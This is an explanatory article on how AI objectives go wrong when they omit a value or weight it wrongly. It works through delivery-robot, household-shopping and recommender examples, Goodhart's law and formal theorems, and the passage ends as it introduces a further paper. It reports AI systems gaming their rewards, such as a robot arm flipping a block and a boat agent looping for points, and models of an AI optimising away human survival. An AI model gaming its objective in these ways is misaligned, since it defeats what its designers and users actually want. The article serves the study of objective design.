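# Omitted Values and Misweighted Values in AI Objectives

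## What is the difference between leaving a value out and giving it the wrong weight?

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the reward, score or instruction that a system works to satisfy. Designers rarely write down everything they want. Two common mistakes are leaving out something people care about and giving it too much or too little weight. These mistakes can produce the same bad behaviour but need different fixes.

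Suppose a robot delivers parcels to customers who want them soon and undamaged, and a broken parcel is as bad for a customer as a ten-minute delay. One designer gives the robot a reward that falls by one point for each second of travel and leaves breakages out. Another designer also subtracts five points for each broken parcel, so a breakage counts as much as five seconds of delay when it should count as much as 600.

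The robot comes to a high kerb. Bumping straight down it saves 20 seconds but breaks a parcel one time in ten. To the customer, the average loss from breakage is worth 60 seconds, so the robot should use the ramp. It takes the kerb under both rewards, because the shortcut earns 20 points when the reward has no breakage term and an average of 19.5 when the reward subtracts five points for each broken parcel.

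The designer can fix the five-point reward by raising the breakage penalty above 200 points, which makes the robot take the ramp. Changing a weight can't fix the reward that has no breakage term, because its only weight is the penalty per second, and the quicker route scores higher however large or small that penalty is. The two rewards also differ on shortcuts that save little time. A shortcut with the same risk that saves three tenths of a second lowers the score under the five-point reward but raises it under the reward without a breakage term.

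### Objectives, proxies and pressure

The *true objective* is what the designer or user actually wants, written as a function of several *attributes* of the world, such as speed, intact parcels and the safety of pedestrians. The *proxy objective* is the one the system actually optimises. Its simplest form is a weighted sum,

P = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ,

where each m is a measure of something and each w is its weight. The ratio of two weights works as an exchange rate. At one point per second and five points per breakage, five saved seconds pay for one broken parcel.

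*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which the proxy omits some of what the human values. The world has L attributes, and the human's utility rises with every one, but the proxy depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Each attribute has a *floor*, the lowest level it can reach, and a resource constraint stops all of them from rising together. The paper's example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but users have limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and leave out diversity and well-being.

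Weights matter because resources are limited. A cleaning robot with unlimited time and some reward for every room will clean them all, whatever the weights are. When time is short, the weights determine which rooms stay dirty. Most things people want also have *diminishing returns*, so the tenth minute saved adds less value than the first. In a plain weighted sum, each extra unit of an attribute adds the same number of points, so maximising the sum often leads to a *corner solution*, an optimum that puts everything into one attribute and nothing into the others.

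How far a flawed proxy leads a system astray depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how thoroughly the system searches for behaviour that scores high. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use the related term "optimization power" for the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which depends on the size of the model, the length of training, and how finely the agent can observe and act. (A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions.)

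The general warning about pressure is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He originally said that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control (quoted in full in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) traces to Strathern in 1997. For example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made line counts a worse guide to productivity than before (Arbital, *Goodhart's Curse*). In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends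 on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, with harm becoming more likely if very large gaps are not too rare.

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Specification gaming is usually called *reward hacking* when a system trained on a reward games that reward, raising the proxy score while the true objective suffers.

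Chatbot designers often have no formula to inspect. Human judges, or AI judges in their place, compare pairs of answers, and developers train a network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer the judges prefer. Its score then serves as the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression. The score combines truthfulness, tone and safety into one number, and a valid proof may get the same score as a fabricated one. The reward model weighs these qualities against each other, but nobody chose the weights or can read them off a list.

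### The reweighting test

An *omitted value* is an attribute of the true objective that no term of the proxy responds to. A *misweighted value* is an attribute that the proxy includes but weights too heavily or too lightly. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* makes much the same distinction between a "subset proxy", which depends on only some of the features that matter, and a proxy that has all the right features but adds them up with the wrong weights.

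A designer can tell the two errors apart by keeping the proxy's terms fixed and varying only their weights, which can be zero or any positive number. If some choice of weights makes the wanted behaviour score strictly higher than the behaviour the designer would reject, the error is in the weights. If no choice does, something is missing or mismeasured. The score must be strictly higher because setting every weight to zero makes all behaviours tie.

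*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values cleaning these rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3, but the reward is 1 for each. If the robot has time to clean either the attic and bedroom or just the kitchen, it chooses the attic and bedroom, because they earn 2 points and the kitchen earns 1. The owner would prefer the kitchen, which is worth 3 to them, against 2.5 for the other two rooms. This is a misweighting, because raising the kitchen's weight above 2 fixes the problem. Now suppose the owner values all three rooms equally, but the reward covers only the attic. If the robot must choose between the attic and the other two rooms together, it cleans the attic whatever positive weight the attic has, because the reward omits the bedroom and kitchen.

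We can't tell how much harm will follow just from whether a value was omitted or misweighted. In the same house, a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen omits a room, but it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from an owner who values all three equally. Equal rewards for all three rooms also never reverse the owner's ranking if the owner's values are 1, 1.5 and 2. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy "hackable" if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, and "unhackable" otherwise. Few proxies are unhackable, and they prove that if the system may choose among all policies, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy just as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards scores all policies the same.

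The reweighting test can mislead, because sometimes no set of weights produces the behaviour a designer wants even though no value is missing or mismeasured. Suppose there are three delivery routes: one scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, one scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and one scores 4 for each. No weights will make the balanced route score highest. At equal weights it earns 8 against 10 for either extreme, and changing the weights only helps one of the extremes. This is a known limit of weighted sums. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they recover only the convex parts of the trade-off frontier, the parts that bulge outward. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) makes the same point for systems with deterministic policies, which always act the same way in the same situation. A system that may randomise could take each extreme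 route half the time and average 5 for each value, which beats 4 and 4. But each customer receives one delivery, not an average, so a designer may still want the balanced route every time. The fault then lies in the weighted sum itself, and a different formula, such as scoring each route by its weaker attribute, fixes it.

### Borderline cases

Mathematically, omitting a value is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Amodei, Olah and colleagues illustrate this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, which will probably knock over a vase in its path. They write that an objective that covers one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. An omission differs from a very low weight in that the designer has no existing measure whose weight can be raised. If the robot already counts breakages but gives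 them zero weight, the designer only has to change a number, but otherwise someone has to think of breakages first and may have to add a sensor. A learned reward may also give a forgotten attribute a weight other than zero. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer trains a reward on dirt, grass and a target but forgets that lava might exist, so the reward assigns lava an arbitrary value, possibly a high one.

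An attribute can also be absent from the formula and still count. If the delivery reward has a term for a smooth ride and none for breakages, raising the smoothness weight still protects parcels, because smooth rides break fewer of them. Whether an attribute counts depends on its *effective weight*, which is how much the proxy rises in practice when the attribute rises. The term comes from psychometrics, where Stanley and Wang gave it a narrower statistical definition around 1970. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows how much an attribute's effective influence can differ from its stated weight. In one example, a dean scores staff by the plain average of publications, teaching and administrative work, all on a common scale. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications correlate with neither. The squared correlation with the final score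 is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two, so teaching has nearly three times the influence of publications even though the index weights them equally.

Suppose the dean now deletes administration and averages the other two. On the same figures, someone who does one unit more administrative work still scores 0.35 higher on average, because good administrators tend to be good teachers. Administration is therefore omitted from the formula but underweighted in practice. However, the 0.35 depends on a correlation that can disappear once staff know the formula, since they can skip their committees and keep teaching without lowering their scores. An effective weight measured before optimisation is therefore weak evidence that a missing value is safe. A designer also cannot always give a value the intended influence by adjusting the stated weights. The correlations in the data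 ruled this out in many of the real indices that Paruolo and colleagues examined.

Rewarding something worthless counts as misweighting, because its weight should be zero and the proxy gives it a positive one. Krakovna and colleagues describe an example from the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where designers wanted an agent to finish the race quickly and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the way. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Cutting the green-block weight to zero fixes the problem if the reward also counts finishing; otherwise, the reward also omits a value. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly writes a learned reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that people's recorded preferences happen to favour, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 would remove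 the spurious feature, but the two parts are not separate in a real reward model, so the designer has no α to set.

The classification also depends on how finely one divides the values. If "quality" is a single attribute, a rating that responds to most of it is an imperfect measure. If quality is split into ten attributes and two of them never affect the rating, the same rating omits two values. In the Lego arm example, if "stacked" is one attribute, the height of the red block's bottom face mismeasures it. Krakovna and colleagues divide it into three criteria: the bottom face must be high, the top face must be above the bottom face, and the red block must be in line with the blue one. On that list, the reward covers the first criterion and omits the other two. Neither description is wrong, but two people who compare omission with misweighting need to agree on the list of attributes first,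 or they will classify the same failure differently.

### Wrong measures and narrow scope

A *mismeasured value* is an attribute that the proxy tries to include through a measure that can fail to match it. For example, a city that wants less congestion might track average commute time or average vehicle speed, and the two can diverge. Pan and colleagues sorted their own experimental rewards into misweighting, "ontological" errors and errors of scope, and they use "ontological" for roughly this kind of mismeasurement. They have no separate class for omission, and they classify a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as ontological, though it is an omission by the definitions used here.

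Mismeasurement turns into omission when the system reaches behaviour that raises the measure and leaves the attribute where it was. French-colonial Hanoi, in the account that *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* retells, paid a bounty for rat tails in order to get rid of rats. As long as catchers killed the rats, tails were a fair count of dead ones, and a higher bounty could buy more of them. Then catchers began to cut off the tails and release the animals to breed. From that point no bounty, however large, paid for a dead rat. Manheim and Garrabrant list four ways in which a measure and a goal separate:

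- Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise in the measure.
- Extreme scores lie in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds.
- Acting on the measure breaks the causal link that made it informative.
- Other people with goals of their own exploit it, as the rat catchers did.

Noise alone rarely amounts to leaving a value out, because a noisy measure still tends to rise with the attribute. The other three can eliminate that relationship entirely.

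*Restricted scope* means measuring an attribute only in some places or at some times. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on highways, because watching every road costs too much, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Restricted scope is an omission if the system can treat the measured part differently from the rest. The traffic controller can clear the highways at the expense of other roads, but it could not favor a random sample of all streets if it couldn't identify which ones were in the sample, so that sample would represent the whole well. Similarly, a delivery company that counts breakages only on weekdays has left weekend breakages out of its reward if the robot can tell what day it is. However large the weekday penalty, it gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking parcels on weekends.

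## How much does each error cost when resources are limited?

The delivery robot went down the same kerb whether its breakage penalty was missing or very small, and the harm to the customer was the same. A case simple enough to calculate can show when the harm differs. In July 2024, the mathematician Jobst Heitzig and others in SatisfIA, a project on AI that meets a goal without overdoing it, posted one in a series on aspiration-based designs. In their model, an agent shops for a household on a fixed budget. It must decide how much of each good to buy, and it may be wrong about how much the household values each one.

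### The shopping model

The household's utility is a weighted sum of logarithms,

U = w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + … + wₖ ln xₖ,

where x is the quantity of a good, w is its weight and ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms have diminishing returns: going from one loaf to two adds as much utility as going from ten to twenty. They also fall without limit as a quantity approaches zero, which matters a great deal for omission.

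The agent chooses f, the share of the budget spent on each good. The quantity it can buy is that share times the budget, divided by the price. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the budget and the prices only add constants to U and don't affect the choice. Spending one more pound on a good adds utility in proportion to w/f. If this ratio were higher for one good than for another, moving a little money to the first would raise U, so the best split makes the ratio the same for every good. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (Rao, 2026) proves the same rule for a learner who divides practice time among skills with diminishing returns. Equal ratios mean that the shares are proportional to the weights, so if the weights add up to 1, each good's best share equals its weight.

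As an illustration, suppose the household has £1,000 and its weights are 0.5 for food, 0.3 for heating and 0.2 for medicine. The best split is £500, £300 and £200. An agent that assumes other weights, v₁, v₂ and v₃, also adding up to 1, spends in those proportions instead, and the household loses

L = w₁ ln(w₁/v₁) + w₂ ln(w₂/v₂) + w₃ ln(w₃/v₃).

This is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the true weights from the assumed ones. Statisticians use it to measure how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and it applies here because the weights add up to 1, as probabilities do. It is zero when the two sets match and positive otherwise.

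Only the ratios between the assumed weights matter. In the post's two-good example, the true weights are 3 and 6, and the agent assumes 0.2 and 1.2. It understates them by factors of 15 and 5, but the ratio between them is off by a factor of only 3. As a result, the agent spends 86% of the budget on the second good instead of the correct 67%. This is as bad for the household as losing 11% of its budget and having the agent spend the rest perfectly.

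### Understating a value and leaving it out

Now let the agent get medicine wrong and keep the other two weights in their true ratio.

| Medicine's weight | Spent on medicine | Utility lost | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 2 | £111 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Divided by 10 | £24 | 0.26 | 23% |
| Divided by 1,000 | 25p | 1.16 | 69% |
| Omitted | £0 | infinite | 100% |

The last column relies on U containing the logarithm of the budget, which makes losing L units of utility equivalent to multiplying the budget by e^(−L). An agent with the right weights and £314 would serve the household as well as one with £1,000 that understates the weight of medicine a thousandfold.

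Halving a weight does little harm because the money goes to other things the household wants. If medicine's weight is understated by a factor of ten, spending on it falls from £200 to £24. The household loses 0.42 units from the lost medicine but still gains 0.16 from spending the other £176 on food and heating. After that, there is hardly any money left to redirect. Each further factor of ten cuts medicine to about a tenth of what it was, and the household loses medicine's true weight times the natural logarithm of ten, or 0.2 × 2.30 ≈ 0.46 units. Understating medicine by a factor of a million therefore loses about 2.54 units, which is severe but finite, and omitting it entirely loses more than any understatement would.

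Whether the loss from an omission is infinite depends on how the utility function is written. Economists often write the same preferences as a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each quantity to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. It ranks every shopping basket exactly as the sum of logarithms does. Cobb-Douglas utility is zero if any good is missing, so the consumer always buys some of each, according to a textbook from Saylor Academy. Omission therefore takes utility to zero rather than to minus infinity. The two versions differ only over gambles. A household with logarithmic utility would refuse any gamble with even a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving it without medicine, and few people value anything that way.

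A spending floor also makes the loss from omitting a value finite. Suppose a rule forces the agent to spend at least £10 on medicine. Omitting medicine then causes a loss of 0.43 units, the same as understating its weight by a factor of about 25. Larger understatements cause no further loss, because the agent is already at the floor.

### Overstating a value

When the agent overstates the weight on medicine, the medicine term in the formula for L is negative, because the household gets more medicine than it would under the best plan. But the assumed weights have to add up to 1, so raising one shrinks all the others, and the household loses more on food and heating than it gains on medicine.

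If the agent overstates medicine tenfold, it spends £714 on medicine, £179 on food and £107 on heating. The loss is 0.57 units, more than double the 0.26 from a tenfold understatement. At a factor of 1,000, overstating leaves about £4 for food and heating together, and the loss is 3.92 units, compared with 1.16 for understating. Overstating is worse here because it takes money from food and heating, which carry 0.8 of the total weight, while understating takes money from medicine, which carries only 0.2. As the overstatement of one value grows without limit, the result approaches that of omitting all the others.

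With the £10 floor in place, giving medicine ten times its proper weight is worse than leaving it out. A designer who suspects a value is missing and adds it with a huge weight to be safe can therefore make the outcome worse.

### Random errors in every weight

Real designers are likely to get several weights wrong at once. The post models this by drawing weights at random. The logarithms of the true weights have standard deviation η, so a larger η means that the goods differ more in importance. The agent's assumed weights equal the true ones times random factors, whose logarithms have standard deviation σ. With k goods, the average loss is approximately

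k × (σ²/2) × e^(η²/2).

These weights add up to k × e^(η²/2) on average, not 1, so the formula amounts to a loss of σ²/2 per unit of weight. Doubling σ quadruples this loss. At σ = 0.1, where weights are typically off by about 10%, the loss is like losing half a percent of the budget. At σ = 1, where a typical error is a factor of 2.7, it is like losing 39%. The approximation works best with many goods and small values of σ and η. It covers only misweighted values, not omitted ones, because the random factors are never zero.

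The post also uses simulations to test whether harder selection on the proxy hurts. It draws random ways of splitting the budget, ranks them by assumed utility, and averages the true utility at each rank over many random households. At σ = 1, average true utility rose with proxy rank all the way to the top, from about −50 for the split ranked 200th from the bottom to about −37 for the top one. At σ = 3, where a typical error is a factor of 20, it rose until about the 95th percentile and then fell sharply. An agent would have done better on average with a split near the 95th percentile than with the top-ranked one, even though its proxy included every value.

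A rough calculation fits this pattern. With many equally important goods, splitting the budget at random loses about 0.58 per unit of weight. Fully optimising the proxy loses about 0.5 at σ = 1 and 4.5 at σ = 3, so an agent with the larger errors would do far better by splitting the budget at random.

The rising curve at σ = 1 is only mildly reassuring. It is an average, and for any single household some higher-scoring splits will usually be worse than lower-scoring ones. The search was also weak, because few random splits come close to the proxy's optimum when there are many goods. That may be why the post found more harm from selection with fewer goods. It also found more harm when the goods were similar in importance.

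### Other utility functions

All of these results assume logarithmic functions. The post uses only logarithms for the shopping problem, but the household example is easy to rerun with other functions.

Suppose first that utility is a weighted sum of the square roots of the budget shares. Returns still diminish, but the square root of zero is zero, so spending nothing on a good is no longer catastrophic. The best shares are now proportional to the squares of the weights, which gives £658 for food, £237 for heating and £105 for medicine. If the agent omits medicine, utility falls from 0.616 to 0.583, a loss of about 5%.

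With linear utility, every pound spent on a good adds the same amount of utility. The best plan is a corner solution that spends the whole £1,000 on food, because food has the highest weight. Omitting medicine doesn't reduce utility, since the household wasn't going to buy any. But if the agent understates food by 25% and overstates heating by 30%, it assumes weights of 0.375 and 0.39 and spends everything on heating. The household then gets 0.3 units of utility instead of 0.5, a loss of 40%.

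Percentage losses in utility are hard to compare across different utility functions, so the table below gives each loss as the share of the budget that would have to be removed, with the rest spent optimally, to lower utility by the same amount.

| Error | Logarithms | Square roots | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine understated tenfold | 23% | 9% | 0% |
| Medicine omitted | 100% | 11% | 0% |
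| Medicine overstated tenfold | 43% | 67% | 60% |
| Food understated by 25%, heating overstated by 30% | 3% | 6% | 40% |

Whether omitting a value does more harm than misweighting it depends on how quickly returns diminish. Omission is the worst of these errors under logarithmic utility and harmless under linear utility. Under square-root utility, it is slightly worse than understating the value's weight tenfold and much less harmful than overstating it tenfold.

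The losses in the linear column depend on which value is omitted. If the agent omitted food, it would spend everything on heating and lose 40%. In Neth's example of a harmless omission, true utility is x + 2y, the two goods can total at most 5, and the proxy counts only y. The proxy and the true objective are both highest when everything goes to y. If the proxy counted only x, the household would lose half the available utility.

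Under linear utility, small errors in the weights can't cause a loss as large as 40%. A weight error has no effect until it changes which good ranks first, and then the whole budget moves at once, but a small error can only swap goods that are close in value. If every weight is within 10% of the truth, the worst possible loss is about 18%. Small errors do much less harm when returns diminish steeply. With logarithmic utility, understating food by 10% and overstating heating by 10% costs only about 0.4% of the budget.

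### Where the curvature comes from

Even when utility is linear, the best outcome can be balanced if the resources needed for each extra unit rise steeply. In another of Neth's examples, utility is happiness plus beauty, and producing x units of happiness and y units of beauty uses 2^x + 2^y of the 20 available units of resources. Neither happiness nor beauty can fall below zero. The best outcome has 3.32 units of each, for a total utility of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness yields 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so utility is 36% lower.

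This is the shopping model in another form. If X = 2^x is the resource spent on happiness and Y = 2^y the resource spent on beauty, then x + y is the sum of their logarithms to base 2, and X + Y can be at most 20. Because beauty has a lower limit, at least one unit of resource always goes to it. An agent that includes beauty but understates its weight by a factor of 19 or more spends only that one unit on it, just as an agent that omits beauty does.

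The shape of the feasible options can also force a corner solution, as with the three delivery routes. Even when a weighted sum can reach the compromises in the middle of a trade-off curve, sufficiently lopsided weights select an endpoint, as *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found by trying a range of weights. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but which can still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that some proxy that includes every attribute leads to the worst point on the trade-off frontier, but not that training is likely to produce such a proxy.

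Diminishing returns in each attribute don't guarantee a balanced optimum either, because the optimum also depends on how the attributes combine. In Rao's model, a learner with several equally useful skills and diminishing returns to practice should practise them all equally if effectiveness is the sum of the skill levels. If only the strongest skill counts, the learner should put all the time into one, and omitting the others from the proxy does no harm. The opposite extreme is goods that are useful only in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes. An agent that omits right shoes from its shopping list wastes the entire budget.

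## When does leaving out one value ruin the whole outcome?

In the shopping model, when medicine was omitted, the household lost everything under logarithmic utility and nothing under linear utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more general results about omission, including a condition under which the harm has no limit.

### The recommendation example

In their model, the human's utility U rises with all L attributes of the world, but the proxy rises with only J of them. A state is possible only if it satisfies the constraint C ≤ 0, and C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up more of what is available. The AI system changes the world step by step, passing only through possible states, and raises the proxy as high as possible. The model assumes nothing else about how the system does this.

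In the paper's example of a system that recommends posts, utility is the sum of revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. Each extra unit of an attribute therefore uses more of this limit than the last. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the limit, and going from 7 to 8 uses 15. Let the floor for each attribute be zero.

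The best plan is an equal split, because whenever two amounts differ, reducing the larger one slightly allows a bigger increase in the smaller one. Four equal amounts x must satisfy 4x² = 100, so each is 5 and the total utility is 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, diversity and well-being add nothing to the score, so both fall to zero. Then 2x² = 100, so revenue and engagement are about 7.07 each and the total utility is 14.1, which is 29% less than with the equal split.

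The loss may not show at first. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. As it raises revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20 at the ideal point, where every amount is 5, before falling to 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility also rises for a while before it falls, so a team that checked the results early would conclude that the proxy was working.

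The damage also depends on what share of the attributes the proxy leaves out. In this example, the best possible total with L attributes is 10√L, and a proxy that includes J of them achieves 10√J. Omitting one attribute of four loses 13% of the best possible total, while omitting one of a hundred loses 0.5%.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

Theorem 1 in the paper is that if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is short:

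1. Suppose the system settles in a state where an omitted attribute, such as well-being, is above its floor.
2. Lower well-being slightly. Because C rises with every attribute, this frees some resources.
3. Use those resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, such as revenue, by an amount small enough to keep the state possible.
4. The proxy rises with revenue and ignores well-being, so the new state scores higher. The original state was not the best available, and the system would not have settled there.

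This argument doesn't depend on the human's utility, so the result is the same however much well-being is worth and however bad the exchange is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes the same pattern, in which a strong optimiser will accept any amount of damage to an omitted feature in return for even the smallest gain in the proxy.

Theorem 1 does not prove that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it may even be the best one, as it was for the household with linear utility that would not have bought medicine anyway.

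### When the loss has no limit

The recommendation system can't do worse than 14.1 with this proxy, because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Lowering their floors would not change that. A negative amount has a positive square, so it would use up attention just as a positive amount does, and the system would gain nothing by going below zero. (Below zero, the example breaks the model's assumption that C rises with every attribute.)

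Theorem 2 requires two conditions for the loss to be unlimited. The first concerns the states that satisfy the constraint, ignoring the floors, and give the human utility of at least u. For every u, the set of these states must be *compact*, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. When both hold, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or below. Because this holds for any u, a sufficiently low floor allows a loss of any size.

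The proof builds on the previous one. Compactness guarantees that, among all possible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the system can still raise that score by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a counted one. The resulting state must be worth less than u, because it scores higher than every state worth at least u. A system that keeps raising its score therefore ends up below u.

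Neth's example of happiness and beauty, where the best possible total is 6.64, meets the first condition. If the proxy counts only happiness, the outcome depends on where the floor for beauty lies:

| Floor for beauty | Happiness | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the first row and the last, the system gives up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness. If the proxy included beauty at a thousandth of its proper weight, beauty would fall to about −5.6 and stop there, no matter how low the floor was set. The infinite loss from omitting medicine under logarithmic utility arose in the same way, because the logarithm of a quantity falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero.

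Compactness fails in the linear example where utility is x + 2y and the two goods can total at most 5. Without floors, giving up x to gain y raises utility indefinitely, so a proxy that counts only y does no harm, although one that counts only x would still be ruinous. When compactness holds, no choice of omitted attributes is safe once the floors are low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that whenever compactness fails, a system can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to a fixed level or better.

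Proposition 1 gives a more recognisable set of conditions that guarantee compactness. It uses the *sensitivity* of an attribute,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on attribute i. Sensitivity must never rise as the attribute rises, and must shrink towards zero. Utility and the constraint must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the resource cost of an extra unit must never fall below some positive minimum. Then each further unit of resource spent on revenue adds less and less value, approaching nothing, while each unit taken from well-being costs at least as much as the one before. Diminishing returns produce this pattern, and so do rising costs.

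### Ruin compared with what?

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong test for whether a proxy does harm. With beauty's floor at zero, a world that starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty has a total of 4, and optimising happiness alone raises the total to 4.25. Compactness holds here, yet the incomplete proxy leaves people better off. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. Squeezing happiness plus beauty into a range from 0 to 1 would make compactness fail, even though the ranking of states would not change and the proxy would lead to the same lopsided world.

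Neth suggests two replacements. Under *Minimal Balance*, every best possible state has some omitted attribute above its floor, so fully optimising the proxy cannot produce the best outcome. Under *Actual Balance*, some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

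Actual Balance is easy to check in the recommendation example. With well-being at zero, the highest possible total is 17.3, so a platform that starts at 18 is certain to lose if the proxy omits well-being. One that starts with 3 of everything, for a total of 12, may gain, and optimising revenue and engagement would bring it to 14.1. Neglecting a value does the most harm to people who already have a lot of it. This test seems more useful to a designer than Theorem 2 because it doesn't need infinite losses, though it still describes only where the system ends up, not how soon it gets there.

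Neither set of conditions compares omission with wrong weights. Every proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems leaves something out, so the theorems can't establish that omission is the worse error. In the recommendation example, wrong weights can do better or worse than omission. A proxy that includes all four attributes but gives diversity and well-being half their proper weight reaches a total of 19.0, compared with 14.1 when those two are omitted. One that includes all four but gives revenue a hundred times its proper weight reaches only 10.3.

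Cross and colleagues study proxies that include every attribute and find a limit to the damage that depends on the shape of the set of possible states. Such a proxy always leads to a state where no attribute can rise without another falling. For that to be the worst state, every other possible state must be better in some attributes and worse in others. They describe this as possible but not very natural. In the recommendation example, the worst state has zero of everything, and no proxy that rewards any of the four attributes would lead there.

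### Can the system pull valued things apart?

A reviewer of the paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell objected that the result depends heavily on assuming everything is "strictly increasing". If C rises with every attribute, then cutting any one of them always frees resources for the others, so the assumption guarantees trade-offs everywhere. Real attributes often support each other. If unhappy users leave a platform, for example, lowering well-being also lowers revenue, and step 3 of the proof fails. Optimizing a proxy that includes only revenue would then keep well-being above its floor.

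A related objection is that a system chooses actions, not states of the world, and most available actions affect many valued things at once. Suppose a recommender can only choose how many posts to show from friends and how many from strangers. If posts from friends improve both engagement and well-being, optimising engagement protects well-being too. The more values a proxy includes, the harder it is to raise all of them while lowering the one it omits. So at any given level of capability, a proxy can be somewhat wrong and still produce roughly what people want.

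Leaving out a value becomes less tolerable as a system becomes more capable. A stronger recommender might discover that arguments between strangers hold attention better than posts from friends, and promoting those arguments would then raise engagement while reducing well-being. On this view, the outcome depends on whether designers get better at teaching a system what they value faster than the system gets better at pursuing the values it was taught at the expense of those it wasn't.

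*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a small model of such a separation. People need two kinds of consumption, C₁ and C₂, where C₂ might be fresh water or breathable air. A powerful AI maximises only C₁. Because C₂ uses resources and doesn't count toward its objective, the AI cuts it to the minimum. In one version, nobody can produce C₁ without C₂ until a new technology exists. Humanity survives until the AI discovers that technology, then dies out once C₂ falls below what people need to live. Years of good results before the discovery would be no evidence that the objective was complete. The model assumes that the technology will arrive, so it illustrates the reply to the objection but doesn't support it. Some values may be easy to separate and others impossible at any level of capability.

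Maier and colleagues reach a similar worry through statistics, building on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work on how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed. If extreme gaps are more common than extreme values of the true goal, selecting the highest proxy scores mostly selects large gaps. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow along any dimension the proxy omits. This is a judgement about real systems, since the mathematics covers only particular families of distributions. Their case for limiting optimisation rests on the more modest claim that nobody can measure the gap well enough to know in advance where the harm begins.

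These models are far from being forecasts. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine what a formal model would need in order to help evaluate the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would cause human extinction. Each requirement they identify makes the model considerably more complicated, and they remain agnostic about the claim.

### How much information does a safe objective need?

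In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about what the designer wants a proxy must contain before a highly capable system can optimise it safely. They do not use a list of attributes. The objectives they study score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

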